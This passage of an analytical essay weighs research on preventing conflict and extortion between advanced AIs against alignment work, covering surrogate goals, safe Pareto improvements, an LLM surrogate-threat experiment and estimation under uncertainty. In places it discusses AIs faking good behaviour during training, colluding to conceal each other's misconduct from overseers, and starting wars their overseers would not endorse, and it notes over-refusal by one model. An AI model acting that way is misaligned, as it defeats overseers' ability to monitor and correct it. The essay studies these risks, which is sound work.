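People who worry about astronomical suffering may have more to fear from alignment that almost works. An AI might care enough about people to keep them alive and create many more, but not enough, or not in the right way, to make their lives good. Reducing Suffering calls such cases near misses. In one example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates an enormous number of minds with severe depression or anxiety. In another,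 an error reverses the sign of the AI's goal, so it makes the world as bad as possible by human standards.

People sometimes make mistakes that reverse what they meant, so a reversed goal is less far-fetched than it sounds. In 2016 an IT worker on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to tell a colleague that a hackers' email was "illegitimate" but wrote "legitimate", which caused harm that a reply full of gibberish would not have.

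Neither kind of near miss requires a second AI. Whether near misses or conflict deserve more attention depends partly on how much suffering each would cause per unit of hardware. The minds with depression would suffer only because of a mistake, whereas a threatener looks for whatever its target dreads most. Suppose the mistaken AI uses all the resources within reach and a threatener uses 1% of them. The threat then causes more suffering only if it causes more than 100 times as much per unit of hardware. If the mistake is also ten times as likely as the threat, the threat must cause more than 1,000 times as much per unit of hardware to create more expected suffering.

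Proponents can answer that accidents are easier to guard against than enemies. Error-correcting memory would deal with many random faults, and separate teams could each write down the AI's goal and compare their versions. But a threatener would look for ways around such safeguards. This is a good reason to study threats separately from sign errors. The argument is weaker for the mistaken idea of happiness, because several teams could easily share that mistake.

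It isn't clear that near misses are worse overall than other failures, either. Reducing Suffering notes that an AI with partly human values might at least know to avoid the worst forms of agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser would not. Near misses seriously compete with AI conflict for the attention of people who want to prevent astronomical suffering, but nobody has shown that they are the more likely source of it.

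### How alignment could create targets

If threats work only against AIs that have something to protect, better alignment could produce more targets. Yudkowsky made this point in 2017 or earlier in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He imagined an AI that contains a complete and correct description of human values but can still be blackmailed. The worst possible outcome by those values is then the most effective threat against it, so a blackmailer has a reason to bring that outcome closer.

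He considered giving the AI an even stronger dislike of some harmless event, such as a meaningless string of characters appearing on paper, so that blackmailers would threaten that instead. This resembles a surrogate goal. But he expected the AI to notice that only its own dislike made the event a danger, and to leave the dislike out of any successor it built. He preferred that early AIs do limited tasks without containing a full description of human values. The people training them could label both death and fates worse than death as "bad", so that the AIs never learned to distinguish the two.

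Alignment could raise the risk before lowering it. Suppose two powerful AIs each have the same independent chance of caring about sentient beings. Threats to create suffering are most likely when exactly one of them cares, because that AI has something to lose and the other doesn't object to causing the harm. The probability that exactly one cares is highest when each has a 50% chance of caring.

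| Chance that each AI cares | Neither cares | Exactly one cares | Both care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 1% | 18% | 81% |

Progress from 10% to 50% nearly triples the share of dangerous pairs, and progress from 50% to 90% reverses the increase. Reducing Suffering describes a similar curve for the risk of near misses, which is close to zero if there is no alignment research or if the research succeeds perfectly, and highest somewhere in between.

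The table depends heavily on the assumption that each AI's alignment succeeds or fails independently. If every developer used the same alignment methods, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and there would be fewer mixed pairs. An alignment technique that one company kept to itself would be worse in this respect than one it shared with its rivals. However, sharing wouldn't be enough if some developers wanted an AI that cared only about hardware. Pairs in which both AIs care aren't entirely safe either, because each might care only about its own side's people.

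None of this makes alignment a bad idea. Most people would accept some added risk of blackmail in exchange for a much lower risk of extinction, and companies will try to align their AIs whatever anyone concludes about threats. But it does mean that only some conflicts between AIs are dangerous, and that the number of dangerous ones will change as alignment improves.

Nobody seems to have published a separate estimate of that size, and telofy's guess combines it with the chance of fighting. Yudkowsky thought fates worse than death were a much smaller target than extinction, since most simple goals would lead an AI merely to kill us, but he gave no figure. Forethought considers threats important enough to justify costly efforts to prevent them, but says it hasn't studied them closely. It adds that people are reluctant to publish on threats because learning about them can make them more likely.

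Estimating how often AI conflict would lead to astronomical suffering requires at least three numbers. If half of all conflicts involved exactly one AI that cared about sentient beings, a fifth of those involved threats to make such beings suffer, and a tenth of these threats ended in astronomical suffering, then one conflict in 100 would produce the outcome that proponents fear most. These fractions are invented. The second may be the hardest to estimate, because an AI that wants hardware could often threaten to destroy hardware instead of threatening to cause suffering.

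## Whether the problem can be left to aligned or more capable AIs

Even a terrible danger is a poor thing to spend money on today if someone better placed will deal with it in time. Skeptics suggest that this could be the AIs themselves or alignment researchers. Conflict wastes things that AIs want, so a superintelligence would have every reason to look for the best way of bargaining, and it would presumably find it sooner than a handful of human researchers. Few overseers would want their AI to start a war that left them worse off than a settlement, so alignment researchers, who work on making AIs do what their overseers want, may already be preventing such wars.

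### Leaving the mathematics to a superintelligence

A skeptic can use a dilemma to argue against human research on AI bargaining. If some way of bargaining benefits every capable agent, they will adopt it without our help. If it suits only some agents, the job is to make sure people build those agents, which sounds a lot like alignment.

DiGiovanni replies, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, that greater ability solves some problems more reliably than others. If two AIs want the same treaty and need only a way to verify it, they have an engineering problem, and more capable AIs will solve more of those. But if they want different treaties, each faces an opponent that is also becoming more capable, so greater ability doesn't get both of them what they want.

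Torges describes a regress. In the earlier example with 100 units of hardware, the Nash rule gave A and B 50 each, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gave A about 67 and B about 33, so A prefers Kalai-Smorodinsky and B prefers Nash. They could use some further procedure to choose between the rules, but any procedure will favour one of them, so they would have to bargain about that too. Training may also have fixed their ideas of fairness before they could reflect, which Torges compares to human upbringing. In Ultimatum Game experiments, the average offer among Western university students was usually 42 to 48% of the money, but average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57%.

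The regress shows that nothing forces the AIs to agree, but not that they probably won't. For instance, they could toss a coin between the two rules, which would give A about 58 units on average and B about 42, leaving both far better off than a ruinous war would. Torges thinks many advanced AIs may be reasonable enough to settle on a rule that both can accept, though he doesn't think training guarantees this.

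He also argues that today's developers are better placed than their AIs to agree on a rule because they know less. A developer that can't tell whether its AI will end up in A's position or B's expects 50 units under either rule, so it loses nothing by accepting one of them and gains a great deal if its rival accepts the same one. Once the AIs know their positions, each stands to gain or lose 17 units depending on which rule is chosen. Developers could agree on compatible training methods, test their AIs against one another before release, or build a single system together.

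This argument does call for early work, because developers won't stay ignorant of who will come out ahead. Alignment research wouldn't replace this work, since two perfectly aligned AIs can still have incompatible rules. But the argument requires developers to understand a danger that few people have heard of while they still don't know who will win, and a company that believes it is winning the race already has a good idea which rule it would prefer.

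### Power before skill

As Clifton warned, AIs may be able to start a destructive conflict before they have the skill to avoid one. They may then bargain as they were trained to, without having thought about it much. In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that current models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background material. This is only the researchers' impression, and they expect models may soon handle many more of these tasks.

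Faster progress would strengthen the related objection that aligned AI assistants could do the research later. If they worked a hundred times as fast as people, they would do a year of today's research in less than four days. Research done now would then matter only if somebody had to make an important decision before the assistants had time to do that research, or if nobody thought to ask them. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, accept much of this. They recommend leaving the assistants most questions that can wait, and thinking instead about how to use the assistants well.

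### When alignment might not be enough

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni also argue that technical work on conflict can make a difference only if AIs sometimes fight even though fighting is costly, and intent alignment is either insufficient or unnecessary for preventing such fights. Alignment is insufficient if AIs trying to do what their overseers want could still start a war that none of the overseers would endorse on reflection. It is unnecessary if researchers can make war less likely even where alignment has failed. If alignment were both sufficient and necessary, separate work would be pointless, because solving alignment would prevent these wars and nobody could influence them if alignment failed.

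An aligned AI should ask its overseers before it does anything irreversible. It would therefore start a war they don't want only if it lacked a skill it needed to reach a settlement or misjudged what they would accept, and consulting them also failed to fix the problem. If each of these two failures occurred independently in one standoff in ten, both would occur in one in a hundred. They might coincide more often, since a sudden crisis makes both more likely.

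Suppose a company builds an AI whose intentions no outsider can verify. The AI later realises that it could avoid a war by proving its intentions to a rival, but that would require a different architecture, and there is no time to build one. Its overseers agree with it completely but can't help. Somebody would have had to raise the issue before the company settled on the design. Alignment research would supply part of the solution, since methods for reading an AI's goals could help a rival as well as the developer. But inspection by a rival raises two problems that a developer doesn't face when inspecting its own AI: secrets could leak, and the rival has to worry about whether the AI it is inspecting is really the one in charge.

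Overseers might also order their AI to make an irrevocable demand because they fear a rival will commit first. Intent alignment alone wouldn't prevent this, because the AI would be doing what they asked, though a good adviser would warn them. Clifton and colleagues propose a manual that tells overseers how to train AIs to avoid such mistakes, and perhaps which subjects to keep an AI from thinking about, such as what distant superintelligences might do. Someone should write the manual before any AI can make such commitments, but it doesn't obviously need to be written now.

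The case for separate work is weaker when the danger is that an AI misreads its overseers' wishes. A disaster might kill the overseers or cut them off, leaving the AI to act on a mistaken belief that they would rather fight than give up 60% of the resources. Or the AI's advice might have distorted their judgement over the years. But teaching AIs what people want, and how people would want to think through a hard decision, is already central to alignment. Conflict researchers would add some useful details, such as how to correct for people's tendency to assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss.

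Preventing spite in AIs whose alignment has failed is a better candidate for work now. Nobody can say in advance what such an AI will want, but Clifton and colleagues think we may be able to predict whether it will be spiteful. Someone watching human evolution might not have guessed what people would come to care about, but could have predicted that they would sometimes want to harm their competitors. Spite could be predicted in the same way in an AI whose training rewards it for outscoring its rivals. A company would have to stop using such contests early, before the AI understands its training well enough to fake good behavior to get through it.

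Alignment researchers also want to prevent AIs from being spiteful. But those who expect alignment to succeed have less reason to ask how a misaligned AI would treat its enemies.

Clifton and colleagues conclude that conflict research deserves some portion of the effort that goes into making AI safe, but they allow that alignment research might be a better use of that effort, even for reducing conflict. Their conclusion is enough to answer the objection that conflict research is redundant, but it is much weaker than the claim that conflict should come first.

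### Surrogate goals

The field's most concrete product is the surrogate goal. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who has left some business decisions to an AI agent. Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the adverts would cost Bob $1,000 and the agent gives in 60% of the time, Alice runs them the other 40% of the time, which costs Bob $400 on average.

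Now suppose Bob makes the agent care exactly as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the adverts. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead. The agent still gives in 60% of the time, and she still loses $100 whenever it refuses, so she is no worse off. But Bob no longer suffers the $400 loss, because burning Alice's money doesn't harm him.

With the agent caring equally about both, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob can give her one by making the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats involving adverts. A threatener might also simply find one threat cheaper to carry out than the other. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) gives the target's expected gain as

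p × T × P(θ_S > θ_O)

where p is the chance that the threatener carries out the threat, T is the harm this would do, and the last term is the chance that the surrogate threat is the cheaper one for the threatener. If p is 0.4, T is $1,000 and that chance is 90%, Bob gains $360.

The drawback is that Bob's bargaining position gets worse when Alice loses less by carrying out her threat. With the payoffs Samin used for Chicken, if carrying out a threat loses the threatener 1 instead of 10, the refusal rate needed to deter it rises from 20% to 50%. Bob therefore wants burning money to be only slightly more attractive to Alice than running adverts.

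He also has to choose the surrogate carefully. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of an agent whose surrogate goal is to prevent murder. A death threat would then endanger both the surrogate goal and the original goal. Even when the goals are unrelated, someone who wants to make the biggest possible threat might target both. A surrogate goal with no upper limit may be safer. Preventing money from being burned fits well, since Alice can always threaten to burn more.

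### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could act as Bob's agent. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In another version, the company threatens to burn an equal amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

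The simplest of their four methods was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt. Another was to fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples of the desired responses. A third split the task into three steps. The model decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote it as an ordinary threat in a new conversation, and then responded to the rewritten threat in another conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals. The fourth method added fine-tuning for the rewriting step. Separate conversations matter because a model that knows nobody will get hurt may be less willing to give in, and a threatener who noticed this would go back to ordinary threats.

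The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and measured the gap between how often a model gave in to the burning threat and how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning brought the rates closest together, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. Neither fine-tuning nor the three-step method detectably changed how models responded to ordinary threats.

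They also tested 1,216 situations without threats to see whether the agents would start worrying about burning money.

| Method | Typical change in the model's choices |
|---|---|
| Three steps | at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | a little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | about 9 points |
| Prompt, without written reasoning | more than 10 points |

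The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, mostly because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores didn't fall.

These models are now very old. The team did its fine-tuning in April 2024 on GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The experiment also had nobody playing Alice, so it shows that a model can respond to two threats in the same way, but it doesn't show that a threatener would believe this and choose the harmless threat.

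The preliminary tests may be more worrying than the main results. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions before the models behaved sensibly enough to study. This is some evidence against assuming that AIs will bargain well by default, though newer models may no longer have the problem.

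The results make surrogate goals look tractable, since a small team got a language model to act as if it had one. But they also support the skeptics, because if the method is this simple, a company with much better models could probably add it quickly once it saw the need.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a more general idea that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced. In their model, people hand a game over to representatives without knowing how they will play it. Before play begins, the people can agree to give the representatives a different game. If the new game has the same strategic structure as the old one, and each outcome is at least as good for everyone as the matching outcome in the old game, nobody loses by switching. The people don't have to agree about what would have happened without the switch.

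Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how this works in a version of Chicken. The second driver has an extra option, conceding outright, which gives him 0 and the first driver 8. He would never choose it on his own, because swerving always gets him more. But the two drivers can agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and reveal their choices at the same time. If at least one writes "swerve", the second driver concedes and the first pays him part of the 8. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

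| Choices | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is halfway between the old one and 5, so the differences between outcomes are half as large, and daring is exactly as tempting, relative to its risks, as before. The agreement has to leave some chance of a crash because if writing "dare" were perfectly safe, both drivers would do it more often, and neither could be sure of gaining from the agreement.

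To find out how often such agreements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs.

| What the players can commit to | Games with a safe Pareto improvement |
|---|---|
| Giving their representatives different goals | 6% |
| Acting on written choices | 9% |
| Acting on written choices and destroying some of their own gains | 11% |
| Acting on written choices and paying each other | 46% |

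Payments make a large difference, but in 33% of all the games only one player could gain from an agreement with payments, and in about 13% both could. A player who gains nothing has no reason to object to an agreement, but also no reason to make an effort to reach one. We can't infer from these percentages how many wars AIs could avoid, because real standoffs aren't random games.

Ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, is one of the games in which payments between the drivers don't help. Every outcome except the crash already gives them the largest possible total, 6, so nothing is left over to improve the other outcomes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld bring in an outsider, who buys a promise from the drivers in advance. The drivers never crash, but if both write "dare", they must together pay the outsider 24, which leaves each with −9, as a crash would have. If each driver dares one time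 in six, the promise is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a unit, and the drivers share the price.

This is an ingenious way to replace destruction with a payment, but it assumes that the players always have enough to make it. In the standoff over the solar system, the AI that cares about suffering would have to give up something whose loss would be as bad as allowing billions of minds to suffer in agony, and it might own nothing that valuable.

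### Whether AIs would adopt these devices unprompted

A skeptic can accept all of these results and still ask why superintelligences would need anyone to tell them. A device that makes everyone better off has obvious appeal, and Yudkowsky considered something like surrogate goals independently, so the idea can't be very hard to find. The Center on Long-Term Risk agrees in its agenda that AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default.

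But each AI also needs a reason to take part. One may refuse, like Clippy in DiGiovanni's example, because it expects the other to demand more once a breakdown would do less harm. They might also prefer different safe Pareto improvements, which brings back the regress.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé addressed these problems in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Their agents use programs that bargain as they would have anyway, but propose a less destructive fallback if bargaining fails. For example, suppose A demands half of the influence over a successor AI's values, while B demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. They fail to agree, but under the fallback they fight for control without the device.

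Under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each prefers to use a program of this kind, and neither ends up worse off than if it had surrendered completely. For the AI that cares about suffering, complete surrender would be much better than having the threat carried out, so this guarantee would rule out the outcome proponents fear most. However, the proof assumes that the agents choose their programs independently, can verify how the other side would have behaved in other circumstances, and do not have some fears about how agents who refuse to take part would bargain.

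The remaining reason to work on this now is that someone might accidentally prevent AIs from adopting surrogate goals later. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval, which seems sensible. But if a war then wiped out humanity, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Surrogate goals may also work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, because an AI that expects its successor to deflect all threats has little to fear from them and may lock in reckless demands before handing over control.

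These problems seem easy to fix. An exception to the rule about changing goals could be written in one sentence, and a capable AI might suggest it. The steps that the agenda itself proposes for AI companies at this stage would take little effort. This is a good case for having a few researchers work on these problems and giving developers some advice, but not for moving large amounts of money away from alignment.

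Skeptics should still avoid counting the AIs' competence twice. Suppose AIs would defuse 90 out of 100 dangerous standoffs on their own, and work done now would defuse two more. The chance of fighting is then 10% without the work, and the work removes a fifth of it. A skeptic who has already lowered the chance of fighting to 10% because AIs are good at settling can't also object that the work removes only 2% of the risk. Skeptics would do better to ask whether anyone could defuse those two. The ten that AIs fail to settle are likely to involve the most hurried, hostile or badly informed AIs, which may be the least likely to use a surrogate goal even if someone has invented it for them.

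## How far the estimates behind the priority can be trusted

Nobody knows whether research done now would defuse two dangerous standoffs in a hundred or none. The case for prioritizing AI conflict multiplies a guess at that share by four other guesses, from the chance that several powerful AIs exist to how bad the suffering would be. A skeptic can find each guess reasonable and still distrust the product, because each is so uncertain. Large probabilities would raise the same worry if they were as poorly known.

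### How errors multiply

Suppose each of the five numbers could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If all five are too low, the true product is 3^5 = 243 times the estimate, and if all five are too high, it is 1/243 of the estimate. The two extremes differ by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000. A funder who estimates that a dollar spent on conflict does a tenth as much good as a dollar spent on alignment would have to accept that it might do anywhere from 1/2,430 as much to 24 times as much.

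This exaggerates the problem, because five guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If each number has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the truth, and the errors are independent, the product has a 90% chance of being within a factor of about 12 of the truth. In the funder's case, a dollar spent on conflict would then do between 1/120 and 1.2 times as much good as one spent on alignment.

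The errors probably aren't fully independent, though. Someone who underrates AIs' skill at bargaining will tend to overestimate both how often they fight and how much they need our help. Other errors cancel out when work on AI conflict is compared with work on alignment. If the future could hold ten times as many minds as the funder assumed, both may become more valuable by a similar factor.

Wide uncertainty doesn't by itself lower an expected value, and it can raise it. A quantity that is equally likely to be a third of the estimate or three times the estimate averages 1.67 times the estimate. Proponents could therefore say that the uncertainty helps their case. This would be a fair reply if conflict had been chosen at random for evaluation, but people usually hear about a cause because somebody compared many causes and thought this one looked best.

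### Why the option that looks best tends to disappoint

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, the decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if none of the estimates is biased. In their simplest example, three options are each worth exactly 0, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. When options differ in value, the one with the highest estimate usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its error was favourable.

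The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives revised figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If the values are one unit apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. At three units apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

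The top-ranked option is likely to be overestimated by more when one option is much harder to estimate than the others. Imagine ten causes of equal value, nine with a typical error of 1 and one with a typical error of 10. The cause with the large error will come top about 44% of the time, and its estimate will then be about 9 units too high on average. A skeptic would say that AI conflict is the cause with the large error.

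Avoiding numbers doesn't prevent the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) describes a donor who compares funding opportunities by how good each one feels. The donor is still choosing the best of several uncertain impressions, so they can still overestimate the one they choose. Supporters of alignment can make the same error, since they also picked their cause from a long list. The curse therefore counts against putting conflict first only if the estimates for conflict are less reliable than those for alignment.

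### Discounting shaky estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start with a prior, meaning what you would expect of such options before seeing any estimates, and to adjust each estimate towards it. You adjust less reliable estimates more. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied this idea to philanthropy in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He illustrated it with a beer-ranking website that in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the average score of 3.66. A beer with a single five-star review gets 3.78, and one with a hundred five-star reviews gets 4.88.

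Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used a formula based on the size of the error. If the prior follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, then

adjusted value = estimate × 1/(1 + error²)

An estimate of 100 with an error of 10 becomes 100 × 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.99. An estimate of 5 with an error of 1 becomes 2.5, so the option with the smaller but better-supported estimate ranks well ahead. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. GiveWell's write-up of the formula uses the example of measuring two people's heights with an instrument that is typically off by 30 inches. The instrument reads 100 inches for Allan and 20 for Bob. Since most people are within a few inches of 69, the best guesses are 69.3 for Allan and 68.5 for Bob.

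We don't know how valuable projects to prevent AI conflict usually are in the way that we know how tall people usually are. Karnofsky accepted that people can rarely justify a prior formally, and he preferred to rely on intuition and on conclusions that several unrelated arguments support. In the comments, a reader called David Barry showed how much the choice of prior affects the estimated cost of saving a life through a typical charity. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it came from the best 5% of charities. If most charities differ from one another by at most a factor of 10, a typical one saves a life for about $260. If they differ by up to a factor of 10,000, a typical one spends about $4,500 per life saved.

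The shape of the prior matters even more. The philosopher Toby Ord agreed with Karnofsky that raw estimates need adjusting, but thought a bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale, was wrong for some of the cases at issue. On Karnofsky's bell curve, an option worth 100 is so improbable that almost no evidence could establish it. Yet some ways of saving lives in poor countries are hundreds of times cheaper than typical ways in rich countries.

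A heavy-tailed prior allows for such outliers. Suppose every option is worth at least 1, one in 100 is worth more than 10, and one in 10,000 is worth more than 100. The average option is then worth 2. Here is what happens to an estimate of 100:

| Prior | Typical error in the estimate | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 10 units | 0.99 |
| Heavy-tailed | 10 units | about 97 |
| Heavy-tailed | a factor of 3 | about 17 |
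| Heavy-tailed | a factor of 10 | about 3 |

With an error of 10 units, the heavy-tailed prior removes nearly all of the discount. This helps proponents only when estimates are that precise, and nobody can estimate the value of conflict research to within 10%. Such estimates are off by multiples, and one that is typically off by a factor of ten ends up barely above the average option. Karnofsky's warning therefore still applies under the heavy-tailed prior, as long as the estimate is as unreliable as skeptics think.

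Proponents can also object that some estimates already account for this skepticism. If Clifton had considered how often grand schemes fail before judging that conflict deserved attention, it would be a mistake to discount his judgment again for the same reason.

### Work that could do harm

Some conflict research might be harmful. More credible commitments can encourage threats, so Clifton concludes that it is unclear whether making AIs better at making commitments and revealing private information would reduce the losses from conflict overall.

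An example with invented numbers shows how this could backfire. Suppose that AIs have a hundred disputes and can't make binding threats. One side makes a threat in ten of them, half the targets refuse, and the threatener follows through after one refusal in five, so there is one disaster. Now suppose that AIs become able to bind themselves. Threats become so profitable that there are sixty of them. Only a fifth of targets dare to refuse, but every refusal leads to disaster, so there are twelve disasters. Better verification might later end the problem, for instance by letting threateners see in advance who would refuse.

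AIs that cooperate better might also collude against humans. Proponents acknowledge this risk and say that an overall assessment of their work should take it into account. For example, a developer might use one AI to report another's misconduct, but if the two AIs had good tools for verifying each other's promises, they could promise to keep quiet.

If research on preventing war between AIs also makes an AI takeover more likely, whether it does net harm depends partly on how bad such a war would be compared with a takeover. Suppose the research makes the worst kind of war less likely by 0.01 percentage points. If that war would be 100 times as bad as a takeover that kills everyone, the research does net harm only if it makes a takeover more likely by more than 1 percentage point. If the two would be equally bad, an increase of more than 0.01 points is enough.

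Recent work in the field tries to avoid some of these dangers. DiGiovanni calls safe Pareto improvements "unusually robust" partly because they leave each side's demands unchanged, as a well-designed surrogate goal does. An intervention that made an AI demand more would make a clash with its rival's demands more likely, and one that made it demand less could let rivals exploit it.

However, an AI that expects protection may bargain more boldly, as an insured driver may take more risks. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an AI demands 60% of the pie, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that its opponent wouldn't use the safe Pareto improvement. If the opponent demands 50% and doesn't use it, the AIs fight without the protection when they would otherwise have settled. Some researchers think AIs should have to bargain as they would have without the protection, but DiGiovanni says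 the exact argument for this requirement is still unclear.

He also warns that attempts to stop AIs from ruling out safe Pareto improvements could have large harmful side effects. This is one reason he plans to test for narrow, clear mistakes rather than try to change how models bargain in general. CLR also plans to keep its benchmark of research ability private for now, because AI companies could use it to train models that are better at conceptual reasoning generally. Even a safe Pareto improvement that works perfectly guarantees a benefit only to the agents that are bargaining, so people could still lose from it if those agents are two misaligned AIs.

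### Possibilities nobody has imagined

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, is concerned with risks that researchers can't even try to estimate because they haven't thought of them. Many of the ways our actions could affect the far future have never occurred to us, and we imagine others too vaguely to say how good or bad they would be, a problem he calls unawareness. He therefore thinks we can't say whether any strategy for improving the world as a whole is better than any other.

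The argument from unawareness comes from one of the main defenders of conflict research. DiGiovanni published *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* in April 2026, then restated the argument two months later in *Cluelessness* (2026) and invited people to refute it.

The argument is about impartial altruists, who care about everyone's welfare, however distant in space or time. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, you need reason to think that an ideal version of yourself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give the first action a higher expected value. If your picture of the consequences is too coarse, you have no such reason. DiGiovanni thinks our picture is always too coarse when the consequences that matter extend across the cosmos, and concludes that impartial concern for others can't justify choosing any action over any other.

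Suppose a project would prevent 10 units of expected harm from war, but would also make AIs more likely to collude. The added risk of collusion might do 1 to 30 units of expected harm, depending on how we imagine a future run by colluding AIs. The project's expected value is therefore between +9 and −20. If nothing we know favours one number in that range over another, DiGiovanni would say picking one is arbitrary.

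This is different from an expected value of zero. If the project were worth exactly zero, an extra benefit of 1 unit would make it worth doing. Here, the same benefit only moves the range to between +10 and −19, so we still can't say whether the project is good or bad.

The most natural reply is that the unknown effects cancel out, since we have no reason to expect more bad surprises than good ones. DiGiovanni answers that each discovery changes what we should expect from the effects we haven't discovered, so they won't stay balanced. He also points out that people trying to improve the far future have often learned things that reversed their view of a project. For example, credible commitments look like an obvious way to prevent war, but they can also make threats more effective.

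Another reply is that our hunches need only be slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni says that we have no direct evidence that hunches about the whole future are even that good, and that we may systematically overlook some kinds of possibility. Critics also point out that we make sensible decisions in ordinary life without foreseeing everything. He replies that in ordinary life we understand much better how our actions work, and we have a record of past successes.

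A commenter on *Cluelessness* made the more practical objection that if DiGiovanni is right, we have no guidance on what to do, so we may as well do whatever would be best if he were wrong. Another commenter answered that we could, but we would no longer be acting for the right reasons. DiGiovanni adds that what would be best depends on where his argument goes wrong. Those who think we should set aside effects we can't assess should arguably work on problems closer to the present, while those who trust their best guesses should take account of as many strange possibilities as they can.

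In August 2026, an online forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible, held a competition for the best critiques of the argument. It attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*), and Elliott Thornley won first prize. The judges were the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, so two of the three had helped make the case for work on AI conflict. They didn't award an additional prize of up to $50,000, and according to *Results*, the winning essays hadn't significantly changed their minds.

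A researcher can accept this argument and still work on AI conflict without contradiction. DiGiovanni stresses that unawareness doesn't affect other values, such as compassion and honesty, and the researcher could act on those. But his agenda's case for safe Pareto improvements is that making them more likely seems promising overall, given the stakes. If the argument from unawareness is sound, that can't be an impartial reason to work on them, let alone to put them first.

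### Whether alignment is on firmer ground

Alignment research also aims at the far future, so unawareness is just as much of a problem for it. DiGiovanni's conclusion rules out any ranking of alignment and conflict research, so a skeptic who uses it against prioritizing conflict can't also say that impartial altruists should put alignment first.

The more ordinary doubts do allow us to compare alignment with conflict. If the estimate for alignment multiplied only three guesses, each with a 90% chance of being within a factor of three, the product would probably be within a factor of 7, compared with 12 for conflict's five guesses. But the number of guesses depends on how finely we divide the argument. We could split the chance of disaster from misaligned AI into the chances that someone builds a dangerous system, that its goals are wrong, and that nobody can stop it. A better reason to trust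 the estimates for alignment is that researchers can already observe some of the failures they worry about.

Even a moderate difference in reliability could reverse the ranking. Suppose the estimate for conflict is 100 and the estimate for alignment is 20. Under the heavy-tailed prior, the uncertainty in conflict's five guesses lowers its estimate to about 6. If alignment's estimate is typically off by only a factor of two, it falls to about 10 and alignment ranks higher. If it is as unreliable as conflict's, it falls to about 3 and conflict still ranks higher. These starting estimates are invented, but they show that a skeptic needs to argue that conflict's estimate is less reliable than alignment's, not just that it is unreliable.

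The risk of accidental harm doesn't seem clearly worse for conflict research than for alignment research. Alignment research can make AI more useful, which may speed up its development, and partial success at alignment can create more targets for threats. The risk also varies a lot within conflict research. Helping AIs make binding commitments could easily backfire. Making them less spiteful seems less likely to backfire, though an AI that never retaliated might invite exploitation.

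Some benefits of alignment work don't depend on forecasts about the far future. A company that stops its AI from lying to customers, for example, has done some good whatever happens later. Conflict research has fewer benefits of this kind so far, though that could change as more businesses let AI agents negotiate for them and other agents start trying to extort them.

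## Tiny probabilities, enormous stakes and worst-case rules

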